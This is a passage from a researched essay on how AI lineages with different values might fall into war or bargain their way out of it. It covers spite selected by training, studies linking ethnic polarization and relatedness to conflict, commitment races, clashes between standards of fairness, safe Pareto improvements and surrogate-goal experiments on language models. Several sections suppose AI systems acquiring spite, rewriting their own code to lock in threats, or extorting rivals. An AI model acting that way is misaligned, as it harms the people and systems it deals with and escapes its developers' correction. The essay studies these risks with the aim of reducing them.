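A taste for risk can also close the bargaining range. Suppose each lineage has 15 units in reserve that a war would use up, so that it ends the war with either 100 or nothing, and that having twice as much is four times as good. An even chance of 100 is then as good as a certain 71. Since each lineage keeps its reserve in peace, it will refuse any share below about 56, and 100 units can't be divided to give both that much. If both can commit to it, they could instead draw lots for the whole stock, which both would prefer to war because it offers the same odds without the destruction. Lots would not help two lineages with an $s$ of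 −1, because equal destruction on both sides makes neither worse off by its own values.

AI training could produce spite if developers select agents for outperforming others. Suppose two agents would each score 10 on a task, but one can give up 2 points to lower the other's score by 5. This would be a mistake if the developer rewards agents for their own scores, but if the developer keeps only the higher scorer, the spiteful agent would be selected with 8 points to the other's 5. Clifton compares this to the pressures that may have led to spite in biological evolution.

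Macé and colleagues describe other ways spite could arise. It can benefit an agent because rivals give way if they expect the agent to fight even when fighting would badly harm it. In the example, a lineage with an $s$ of −0.5 holds out for 45 instead of 35. A system might also copy vengeful behaviour from people. Or training might leave a habit of excessive punishment in place. If every agent cooperates for fear of ruthless retaliation, nobody retaliates during training, so training doesn't correct the agents that would punish excessively.

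Developers could reduce these pressures by scoring agents on their absolute performance, rewarding them for benefiting others, and removing vengeful examples from the training data. Macé and colleagues like such measures because they might prevent some of the worst outcomes even if a system's goals were wrong in other respects, but they are not confident that the measures will work. Developers would need a good test to distinguish spite from justified punishment, which can deter aggression. A less spiteful system might also get worse deals from its rivals, though Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how spiteful a system is.

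AI systems can develop conflict-seeking preferences whether their values are similar or very different. Two copies of a model that had learned to harm its competitors might be spiteful towards each other, and two lineages with completely different goals might have no spite. Diversity adds to the danger mainly by creating more chances for a spiteful lineage to appear, as it does with other harmful agents. Screening lineages for spite would reduce this risk and preserve most of their moral differences, but it would exclude views on which wrongdoers' suffering is good in itself.

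### Rival gods and an environmentalist

Similar values can also leave two parties with less to offer each other. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob worship different deities and agree that nobody can worship both at once, so Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, an environmentalist. Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences".

An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect the chance of war. Suppose Annie has to share ten plots of land, five in a city and five in a forest, with either Bob or Claudia. Annie and Bob each value a city plot at 1, because it is a good site for a temple, and a forest plot at 0.2. Claudia values a city plot at 0.2 and a forest plot at 1. An even chance of winning all ten plots is worth 3 to each of them, before subtracting the losses from fighting.

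Annie and Bob can get 3 each by dividing both kinds of land evenly, and no exchange would make both better off. All they gain from peace is avoiding the losses of war. Annie and Claudia can get 5 each if Annie takes the city and Claudia takes the forest. Each would lose 2 more by fighting than in the first case, so they have more reason to find a settlement and more room for mistakes in reaching one.

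Two AI lineages could be in Annie and Bob's position if both wanted to create as much pleasure as possible but disagreed about which computations feel pleasure. Each would want every galaxy and would think the other's galaxies were wasted.

But if Annie thought a temple to Bob's god was worth half as much as one to her own, they would be in the first row of the earlier table, where almost any split is better than war. So small differences are dangerous mainly when outcomes lose most of their value if they depart even slightly from a lineage's ideal, which may be common if there is "no easy eutopia". However, Forethought's argument about small differences is about how much the parties gain from compromise, and parties that would gain little from trade may still leave each other alone.

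### Wars between related peoples

*War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2013) illustrates the same idea with two people in a room with a ham sandwich and a chicken sandwich. If their tastes are similar, they will probably want the same sandwich and may fight over it. If their tastes differ, both can be happy. But if the room has a single television, people with similar tastes can agree on what to watch, while people with different tastes may fight over the remote control.

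One person can use a rival good, such as a sandwich, only by depriving another, whereas many people can watch the same television programme, which is a public good. Spolaore and Wacziarg argue that states have mostly fought over rival goods such as territory and natural resources, so similar populations, which tend to want the same things, should fight each other more.

Their model resembles a family tree of AI lineages. There are two types of prize, and each population has some chance of inheriting its parent population's favourite. If that chance is 80%, two sibling populations have the same favourite 68% of the time, and two cousin populations 56% of the time. When the losses from war are large enough that populations fight only for their favourite type, two populations go to war if both favour the type at stake. The chance of war is then 34% for siblings and 28% for cousins.

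Spolaore and Wacziarg tested the prediction on more than 13,000 pairs of countries between 1816 and 2001. They measured how closely related two populations were by comparing genes that change randomly at a fairly steady rate, since differences in these genes indicate how long ago the populations separated. About 54% of the full-scale wars were between countries in the most closely related quarter of pairs. Only ten were between countries in the most distant quarter, and seven of those involved South Africa, which was then ruled by people of European descent.

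Neighbouring populations are often closely related, so geography explains some of this pattern. After allowing for distance, shared borders, access to the same sea and similar factors, Spolaore and Wacziarg found that one standard deviation more genetic distance reduced the chance that two countries had ever been in armed conflict by about 24%, from an average of 5.6% to 4.3%. The reduction was 37% when they used the populations of 1500 to correct for later migration and errors in measurement. The pattern held within Europe, among pairs with no European country, and after the end of the Cold War.

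This is good evidence that distant peoples don't fight more, but weaker evidence that similar preferences cause war, because the correlation has more than one possible explanation. In an earlier draft, Spolaore and Wacziarg suggested that related peoples interact more and so have more to quarrel about. In the published version (2016), they added that rulers prefer to conquer people like their own, who will disagree less about how to govern the enlarged state. If contact is the main cause, similar AI lineages that seldom dealt with each other would not be especially likely to fight.

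Genes are also only an indirect measure of values. Spolaore and Wacziarg cite research by Desmet and colleagues, who found that genetically closer European populations gave more similar answers to 430 survey questions about norms and values. That supports using genes as a rough guide, but two peoples can agree about family life and religion and still differ in what they would fight for.

### Two large groups or many small ones

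Research on civil wars asks how the number and size of groups affect conflict, which matters for deciding how many lineages to have. The simplest measure of diversity is fractionalization, the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups. It rises as a society splits into more groups. In 1994 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a different measure, polarization, which is highest when two large groups face each other. Leaving out a constant, it is

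$$P=\sum_i\sum_j \pi_i^{1+\alpha}\,\pi_j\,d_{ij}$$

where $\pi_i$ is group $i$'s share of the population, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between groups $i$ and $j$, and $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight large groups get.

Suppose there are $n$ equal groups, all at distance 1 from each other, and $\alpha$ is 1. Each group has $n-1$ opponents, and each pairing adds $1/n^3$ in each direction, so polarization is $(1/n)(1-1/n)$. Fractionalization is $1-1/n$.

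| Equal groups | Polarization | Fractionalization |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

A population split 90% to 10% between two groups also has a polarization of 0.09. Wider differences increase polarization under the formula, but ten equal groups would need to be almost three times as far apart as two equal groups to reach the same score.

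Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, tested whether polarization explains civil wars better than fractionalization does. They drew on the political scientist Donald Horowitz, who argued that violence is more common in societies where a large minority faces a majority than in very uniform or very diverse ones. Their measure of polarization treats all groups as equally distant from one another. Using data on 138 countries from 1960 to 1999, they found that ethnic polarization predicted which countries had civil wars. They suggested that earlier researchers had found no effect of diversity because they had measured it by fractionalization.

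*Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2012) studied 138 countries from 1960 to 2008 and found that ethnic polarization and fractionalization both made conflict more likely. It counted conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Moving from low polarization (the 20th percentile) to high polarization (the 80th) raised the chance of conflict in a five-year period from about 13% to 29%. The same change in fractionalization raised it from 12% to 25%.

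In their theory, polarization matters more when the prize for winning is public, such as control over policy or religious dominance, and fractionalization matters more when it is private and the winners divide it among themselves, as with oil revenue. Esteban and colleagues tested this by using autocracy as a sign of a public prize, since an autocrat can impose policies on everyone, and oil reserves as a sign of a private one. The results fitted the theory well.

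Neither study shows clearly that polarization starts wars. Schneider and Wiesehomeier, in a comment on *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, point out that Montalvo and Reynal-Querol counted every period in which a war was going on, so a long war counted several times. When Schneider and Wiesehomeier counted only outbreaks of civil war, the effect of polarization shrank and was no longer statistically significant. In a larger dataset that included minor conflicts, the effect was significant but only about half the original estimate. One possible reason is that polarization prolongs wars more than it causes them. Esteban and colleagues likewise say that their theory explains how intense a conflict becomes, not what triggers it.

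The scores also depend heavily on how researchers define the groups. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol treated Protestants and Catholics as one religious group, which gave the United Kingdom a religious polarization score of 0.14. Schneider and Wiesehomeier separated them, which raised the score to 0.55. Their changes reduced Peru's score from 0.88 to 0.36.

The tests provide even less evidence about how far apart the groups' values are. Esteban and colleagues had no data on what each group wanted, so they used the distance between languages. Their main formula puts Spanish and Basque, which are unrelated, at a distance of 1, and Spanish and Catalan at about 0.04. This comes close to just separating related languages from unrelated ones, so we can learn little from it about whether a moderate difference in values is more dangerous than a small one.

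### From ethnic groups to AI lineages

The polarization studies suggest that two large lineages would be the worst arrangement for peace and that many small ones would be safer. Two lineages would also provide a weaker hedge than ten. But the argument about peace works best for contests over a public prize, such as the power to set one policy for the whole world. *Groups in Conflict* (Mayoral and Ray, 2016) finds that groups in conflict tend to be large when the prize is public and small when it is private. Ten small lineages might therefore avoid a struggle for world government and still fight over private prizes such as computer chips. They would also form 45 pairs that could go to war, and they might join two opposing alliances, which would bring back the polarization.

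The choice between separate lineages and a joint system also depends on what the lineages would be fighting over. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2017), in *The Political Economy of Heterogeneity and Conflict*, conclude that dissimilar groups fight more over public goods and similar groups fight more over rival goods. If a joint AI system set a single policy for everyone, that policy would be a public good, so very different lineages would have the most to fight about. If they could divide the world's resources instead, their differences might reduce conflict, as long as they wanted different parts.

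The comparison between human groups and AI lineages is weakest in assuming that different values lead to different needs. Peoples with different traditions may want different land because they farm or trade in different ways. AI systems with completely different goals might all need the same chips, electricity and raw materials. Two lineages would be most likely to need different things if at least one cared about particular places or things, such as forests, or was easy to satisfy.

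The effect of group size may not carry over to AI systems either. The theory that Esteban and colleagues tested assumes that individuals decide how much time, effort and risk to contribute to their group's cause. Human groups often struggle to get people to contribute. A lineage of thousands of obedient copies might not have this problem, and its strength would depend more on its computing power than on its number of members.

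AI lineages could also go to war because they reason differently, even if they had the same values. Goldstein lists differences in how AI systems and people analyse information as a cause of war between them, and AI lineages with different designs could have the same problem. People could avoid this by building lineages that reason alike but have different values, though such lineages may be more likely to make the same moral mistakes.

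## Can AI systems commit themselves without racing into incompatible demands?

Binding commitments would let two lineages rely on each other's promises, but each could also bind itself to a demand that the other will never meet. Whether they can get the benefit without the danger depends on when they commit and what they know about each other then.

### The advantage of having no choice

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that this works only if the other party believes the commitment.

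The standard illustration is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Giving up an option can also help everyone. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* notes that a party that rules out a threat may encourage others to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues write that an AI system could earn trust by binding itself to erase any private information it receives.

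*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that AI systems may be able to make commitments that people can't. For instance, a system might rewrite its own code so that it can't back down, or build a successor that can't. Human societies also restrict what people can commit to. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict observes that the law doesn't usually let people who make threats arrange to go to prison if they fail to carry them out. AI lineages might face no such restriction.

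*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the target to give in, and will give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms to the rest, so each agent has a reason to commit before it learns what the others will do, and perhaps before it has thought carefully.

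"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. If A correctly predicts that B will make an extreme demand and lowers its own demand in response, B has won the race even though it hasn't committed yet.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. One answer is that people can seldom bind themselves for life, but an AI system could do so by changing its code. Its victims might also be less able to retaliate, and it might care less about its reputation.

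### When it pays to demand more

Suppose lineages A and B must divide 100 units of hardware. Each commits to demanding either 40 or 60 before it knows what the other has done. If the demands add up to more than 100, both get nothing.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | 40 each | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| A demands 60 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | Nothing for either |

A is guaranteed 40 if it demands 40. If it thinks B will demand 40 with probability $q$, demanding 60 is worth $60q$ on average, which is more than 40 whenever $q$ is above two-thirds. If A thinks the probability is 75%, demanding 60 is worth 45 on average, so A demands 60. If B believes the same about A, it also demands 60, and both get nothing.

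Each lineage made the best choice given its beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong, and neither could correct them in time. Accurate beliefs wouldn't remove the danger completely. In one equilibrium of this game, each lineage demands 60 a third of the time and knows the other does too, so their demands clash in one case out of nine.

Whether A gains by demanding 60 also depends on what happens after a clash. If a clash led to a war like the one in the earlier hardware example, where each side expected to end up with 35, A would gain by demanding 60 whenever the other side was more than 20% likely to demand 40. If it led to executed threats that were as bad for A as losing 60 units, A would need to be more than 83% sure that the other side would demand 40. As with the gamble on a rival's strength, worse destruction makes lineages more cautious, but a lineage that hardly minded the destruction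 would still be willing to gamble.

### Three ways to avoid a clash, and how each can fail

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni asks why AI systems would ever make incompatible demands if they could make credible conditional commitments and had overcome the problem of private information. The essay examines three ways such systems might try to coordinate.

B could read A's commitment in a trusted register before making its own, so that it could always choose a compatible demand. But A can anticipate this and commit to demanding more from anyone who looked first, because a party that looks is probably willing to adapt. A could also monitor the register and lock in a high demand as soon as B reads it. B therefore has to choose between looking, which is safe but leads to a worse deal, and committing without looking, which is risky but might lead to a better one. B takes the risk if it is confident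 enough that A's demand will be moderate.

Being able to see each other's commitments can help or harm. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda points out that a country that monitors its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device. But in a game of chicken, a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen.

B could instead commit without looking but add a condition: "I demand 60, but I will take 40 if our demands clash." The next table shows what A gets in the demand game if each lineage can use this policy.

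| A's policy | B always demands 40 | B demands 60 but backs down | B always demands 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always demand 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Demand 60 but back down | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Always demand 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Backing down is never worse than always demanding 40, and two lineages that both back down avoid disaster. But if A knows that B will back down, A can get 60 by holding firm. If A is unsure whether B will back down, it faces the same gamble as before, and does better on average by holding firm if the chance that B will back down is above two-thirds. DiGiovanni adds that A could commit to demanding more from any party whose policy is to back down.

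Finally, A and B might reason so similarly that each could treat its own choice as a guide to the other's. If both expected to make the same demand, both would choose 40, because both demanding 60 would leave them with nothing. Besides following the same theory of rational choice, they would have to describe the situation the same way, consider the same evidence and take the same shortcuts in their calculations.

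DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic that rational agents would fall into several clusters, and that similarity would let them predict only agents in their own cluster. Two copies of one model might belong to the same cluster, but lineages that different developers designed and trained to hold different values might not. The independence that makes such lineages useful as a hedge against moral error could therefore also make them worse at anticipating each other's demands.

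Experience should help, but perhaps not enough. The lineages' earlier dealings might have involved much lower stakes, and their beliefs about each other would have changed over that time. It is unclear how A should use that record to predict what B will do when they are dividing most of the world's resources.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Extreme demands are riskier than fair ones, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand. But DiGiovanni argues that we can't be confident every AI system would consider conflict too great a risk to take for a chance at a better deal.

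### Disagreeing about what is fair

If the lineages could demand any share of the hardware, 50 each would be an obvious way to divide it. When their values differ, there may be no obvious equivalent to an even split, and each may reject the other's idea of a fair deal as exploitation, as Torges warned.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two systems meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war, although both had only meant to protect themselves.

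*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies cases where developers have separately trained their systems to follow incompatible standards for choosing between mutually beneficial deals. The paper calls this "normative disagreement".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that A and B can carry out one of two joint projects. The first is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, while the second is worth 2 to each. A utilitarian standard favours the first project because the total is 5 rather than 4. An egalitarian standard favours the second because the worse-off party gets 2 rather than 1. The Nash standard favours tossing a coin, which gives A 3 and B 1.5 on average, because the product of these is 4.5, compared with 4 for either project alone. All three standards are impartial because they would treat A and B the same way if the two swapped places.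 But if A insists on the first project and B on the second, both get nothing.

Different values make it even harder for AI systems to agree on what is fair. The utilitarian and egalitarian standards assume that one side's gains can be compared with the other's, but there may be no natural exchange rate between the bliss that one lineage wants and the untouched forests that another wants. A lineage's idea of fairness may also follow from its morality, since a lineage that wants the greatest total wellbeing would naturally prefer the deal with the greatest total.

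Stastny and colleagues tested the effect of normative disagreement by training simple AI agents to play four repeated games. Two of these, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two have several, and the players disagree about which is best. One of these last two closely resembles the choice between the two projects.

The other is a modified Coin Game in which two players collect coins on a grid. They can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which produces the greatest total reward but benefits one player more. Each player can also collect certain other coins alone. An egalitarian would let the disadvantaged player take some of these without punishment, while a utilitarian would want both players to collect only the shared coins.

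Stastny and colleagues used two training methods that usually produce cooperation. In the first, each agent takes into account how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns. In the second, each agent follows a chosen standard of fairness and punishes a partner that departs from it. The researchers then compared pairs of agents that had trained together with pairs that had trained separately.

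Separately trained agents typically still cooperated in the two games with one obvious way to do so. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents that followed the same standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those that followed different standards did much worse. In the modified Coin Game, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it.

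This shows that training each system to cooperate is not enough, but the games were very simple and the agents knew each other's rewards, so the results can't show how often powerful AI systems would clash. In one encouraging exception, nearly all the agents trained with the first method in the modified Coin Game came to behave in a roughly egalitarian way, so the remaining differences in their standards caused little extra trouble.

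As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose "norm-adaptive" policies, which can follow more than one standard of fairness. Their version gives each agent a list of acceptable standards. If its partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again from its list instead of punishing, though it still punishes real cheating. This improved cooperation considerably, even when only one of the two agents was flexible. In the repeated choice between two joint outcomes, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

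But flexible agents are easier to exploit. If B would accept either project but A would accept only the first, they will carry out the first, and B will get 1 instead of 2. B therefore has a reason to remove standards from its list, just as a lineage in the demand game has a reason not to back down.

Stastny and colleagues prove that this trade-off has no complete solution. Suppose A follows a utilitarian standard and B an egalitarian one, and neither would have reason to change its policy if its partner shared its standard. When they meet, neither can get more than it would under the standard that is worse for it. In the example, this limits A to 2 and B to 1. Any policy that did better against partners with different standards could be exploited.

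The common bargaining guidelines that Torges suggests could avoid much of this trouble and preserve most of the moral diversity. But the AI systems would give up independent views about fairness, which the hedge may also need to protect.

### Refusing to reward an early demand

Some optimists think capable agents would never let others gain by committing early. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that commitment races occur only between agents that foolishly give in to anyone who seems committed.

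Yudkowsky instead proposes refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose B thinks 50 is a fair share and A demands 60. If B accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, A can expect slightly less than 50, so it would have done better to demand 50. If A demands 80, B accepts with probability slightly below 5/8. A gains nothing by committing earlier, because B's response depends only on the size of the demand.

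B's policy works well if A takes it into account when choosing its demand, but DiGiovanni objects that A may not. B doesn't let A's demand determine its policy because A could then exploit it, and A may reason the same way about B. If A expects most lineages to give in to a firm demand, it may commit to 60 without finding out how B will respond. A might also sincerely believe that 60 is its fair share. In either case, B's policy leads to a clash about one time in six. That risk is reasonable in a game for ten dollars, but not when a clash could mean a war that destroys a civilisation.

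Even so, the policy reduces the reward for aggression. If most lineages adopted it and others could see that they had, lineages that made extreme demands would do no better than fair ones and would have fewer resources for building successors. The danger is greatest in a lineage's first important encounters, before anyone has reliable evidence of how others respond. Yudkowsky conceded in the same discussion that this described properties a solution should have and was not derived from first principles.

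### Removing the need to hurry

Another reply is that a suitable decision theory would make early commitment unnecessary. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned about its current situation. It could take its time, because learning about a rival's demand wouldn't make it give in if its original policy was to stand firm.

DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, if others could verify that the agent was updateless. For example, a lineage wouldn't get into a war just because it had committed before thinking of some reasonable way to divide the resources. But if A and B both refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are again playing a game of Chicken in which both drivers choose at once. Each will demand 60 if its original beliefs made it confident enough that the other would demand 40, and they may not have started with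 the same beliefs.

The forum essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) also argues that AI systems don't need to hurry to commit. A system only has to commit before it examines its rival's commitment, and it can postpone examining it for as long as it likes. The essay adds that a small clash needn't become a disaster. Suppose each side demands 51 units out of 100. Each first destroys whatever the other has above 49, then destroys a further half unit of the other's share for every unit by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47, so the clash wastes only 6 units.

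If both sides demanded 60 under the same rule, each would get 20. That is much better than getting nothing, but it makes an aggressive demand more tempting. In the demand game, demanding 60 would now be worthwhile if the other side were more than 50% likely to demand 40, down from 67% without the rule.

The essay's author soon lost confidence in the argument, giving it a 75% chance of being right in an early update and reporting a potentially fatal flaw three days later. A system seems to gain by giving in to any rival that committed without considering how the system would respond, because refusing couldn't have deterred that rival and giving in avoids a clash. But if every system reasons this way, those that commit without thinking will win, and the race may start again.

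### A rule for bargaining across standards of fairness

In an earlier essay, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposes a rule for parties that honestly disagree about fairness. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if neither ever does. One player thinks 12–12 is fair, while the other thinks it is fair for the first player to get 11 and for itself to get 13.

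If the first player accepts the second player's standard of 11–13, others will have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. If both players insist on their own standards, each gets only 8. Yudkowsky suggests that they could settle on 10–11. The second player then gets less than the 12 it would have had under the first player's standard, so it hasn't profited from disagreeing. The first player also gets less than the 11 it would have had under the second player's standard, but both still get more than 8.

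The same rule would let A and B avoid a clash over the hardware. If A thought a 60–40 split in its favour was fair and B thought 50–50 was fair, they could settle on 49 for A and 39 for B, which would waste 12 units. Each could start with its ideal split, then offer alternatives that were worse for both until they reached one that both would accept. *Cooperative Oracles* develops the idea mathematically by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

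A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested a less wasteful version in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. A would get 50 and B 40, the most Stastny and colleagues' limit allows. But A's view of fairness would then affect only B's share, so even a slightly spiteful A could insist that B deserved nothing without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's version discourages this because each side gets less when it makes a more self-serving claim.

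Applying the rule requires each side to know how good a deal is for the other, including the other's alternatives. Yudkowsky gives the example of offering someone fewer paperclips at an unfairly low price, which is no penalty if the buyer can get the same offer next door and end up with as many paperclips as before. Lineages with very different values might find it especially hard to tell whether a smaller offer is a real loss to the other side.

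The rule also works only if both sides agree to use it. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI system called Clippy bargaining with an aligned one called Friendly. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without a fight, and Clippy wouldn't mind a fight very much. If Clippy agreed to the rule, Friendly would know that incompatible demands could no longer lead to a damaging fight, and might demand more. Clippy therefore refuses to agree to it.

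Friendly could promise not to demand more than it would have demanded if Clippy had refused. To make this promise credible, it would have to prove how it would have behaved in a situation that never arose, which may be harder than proving what its code will do now. DiGiovanni thinks Clippy is probably wrong to be so confident, but one such mistake is enough to cause a war.

As with inspection and joint successors, AI systems might need these solutions before working them out. In the discussion of the 2019 essay, Kokotajlo expects AI systems to handle commitments better than people do, but still considers the problem a top priority. Kokotajlo suggests, among other things, that AI systems should find and adopt a good bargaining strategy before thinking in detail about what hostile rivals might commit to. Developers would have to build in this restraint early, because a system can't unlearn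 a rival's threat after thinking it through.

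## Can the harm from a failed bargain be limited in advance?

Two lineages that might make incompatible demands can still agree beforehand to make a clash less destructive. In the earlier example, two equally strong lineages, A and B, contest hardware worth 100. They could agree that if they fail to reach a deal, a lottery with the same odds as the war will decide who gets the hardware. This idea comes from DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2025). With the lottery, each would expect 50 from a failed bargain instead of 35, and they wouldn't have to agree on a fair split.

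A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) imagine people who send representatives to play a game for them. The people trust the representatives' skill but don't know what they will do. They can jointly tell the representatives to ignore some actions and to value the outcomes differently than the people do. With the right instructions, everyone does at least as well as they would have without them, whatever the representatives choose, so nobody has to estimate how likely each outcome is.

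DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) mentions a historical precedent, single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies. AI systems might similarly bargain as usual but accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree.

The lottery is safe only if both lineages keep making the demands they would have made without it. In the earlier demand game, the risk of war meant that A should demand 60 instead of 40 only if B was more than 20% likely to demand 40. With the lottery, A gets at least 50 on average by demanding 60, so it should demand 60 whatever it expects B to do.

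### Improving every outcome together

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) avoid this temptation by improving the other outcomes along with the worst one. Their example is a version of Chicken in which each driver can dare (keep driving) or swerve. The drivers agree to replace each payoff $v$ with $0.5v + 2.5$.

| Drivers' choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
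|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Neither driver does worse in any row, and when both dare, each gets −2 instead of −9. The choice between daring and swerving stays the same, because the rule halves every gap between a driver's payoffs. In both versions, a driver does better by daring if the chance that the other will dare is below one in six. If the agreement had raised only the −9 to −2, a driver would have done better by daring whenever that chance was below 40%.

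The drivers might be unable to agree on a single outcome. If each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects 5 and will refuse anything less, but their payoffs can total at most 8. Both can still accept the new payoffs, because a driver who is right about the other loses nothing and one who is wrong gets −2 instead of −9.

To produce these payoffs, the drivers play what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. They commit to act on the result, then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never normally choose this, because swerving is always better, but it produces the largest total. If either paper says "swerve", the second driver concedes and the first gives back part of the 8. If both say "dare", a random draw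 makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each. Some loss has to remain because daring would otherwise become more tempting.

This improvement depends on the option to concede. In ordinary Chicken, every outcome except the crash already gives the drivers a total of 6, so payments between them can't help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the drivers could instead sell an outsider a promise that, if both papers read "dare", they will both swerve and pay the outsider 24 between them. That would leave each driver with −9, the same as after a crash. If each driver dares one time in six, the promise is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit, and the drivers keep the price they sold it for whatever happens. But the outsider profits when both drivers dare, so it must have no way to influence them. If the parties were lineages that controlled most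 of the world's resources, they might also struggle to find a buyer who could make them pay.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often different methods could produce a safe Pareto improvement. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player.

| Method | Share of games with an SPI |
|---|---|
| Giving representatives different goals (the 2022 method) | 6.4% |
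| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
| Token game in which players can also destroy some of their own gains | 10.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% |

Payments make a large difference, but only one player could gain in 71% of the games where a token game with payments worked. Both could gain in about 13% of all the games. A lineage that gains nothing has little reason to take part, even if it loses nothing. The games' payoffs were random, which makes them a poor guide to wars. Wars usually harm both sides, so they may leave more room for improvement.

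### Drawing threats towards something harmless

Another way to limit the damage is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, which draws threats towards something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can prepare by making his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs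 her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

Alice has no reason to object, because Bob's agent is as likely to give in as before. For the same reason, others could still extort resources from a lineage with good values that adopted a surrogate goal. The goal would only prevent the suffering that might follow if the lineage refused.

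The new threat also has to cost Alice about as much as the old one. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this as a bargain over how much Bob will pay to avoid a threat. If Alice carries out the threat, Bob loses $T$ and Alice loses $C$. The threat's credibility, $\alpha$, is between 0 and 1. Under the Nash bargaining solution, Bob pays

$$R = \frac{\alpha(T-C)}{2}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that carrying out a fully credible threat would harm Bob by 60 and Alice by 20. Bob pays 20. If the surrogate threat harmed Alice by only 10 and Bob's agent disliked it just as much, he would pay 25. Alice would have no reason to switch to a surrogate threat that harmed her by more than 20.

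Bob may not know how burdensome each threat would be for Alice. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann considers this kind of private information one of the two main obstacles to the method. DiGiovanni suggests that Bob could ensure that a slightly less burdensome surrogate threat is as effective as the original, which would give Alice a reason to switch even if she had some doubts about his agent. Bob would give up slightly more on average in return for protection from the worst outcome.

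### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. A model passes the test if it gives in to the surrogate threat as often as it normally gives in to the original one.

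The researchers compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to respond to surrogate threats as it would to the originals.
- A three-step procedure had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary threat and respond to the translation, with each step in a separate conversation.
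- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned to do the translation.

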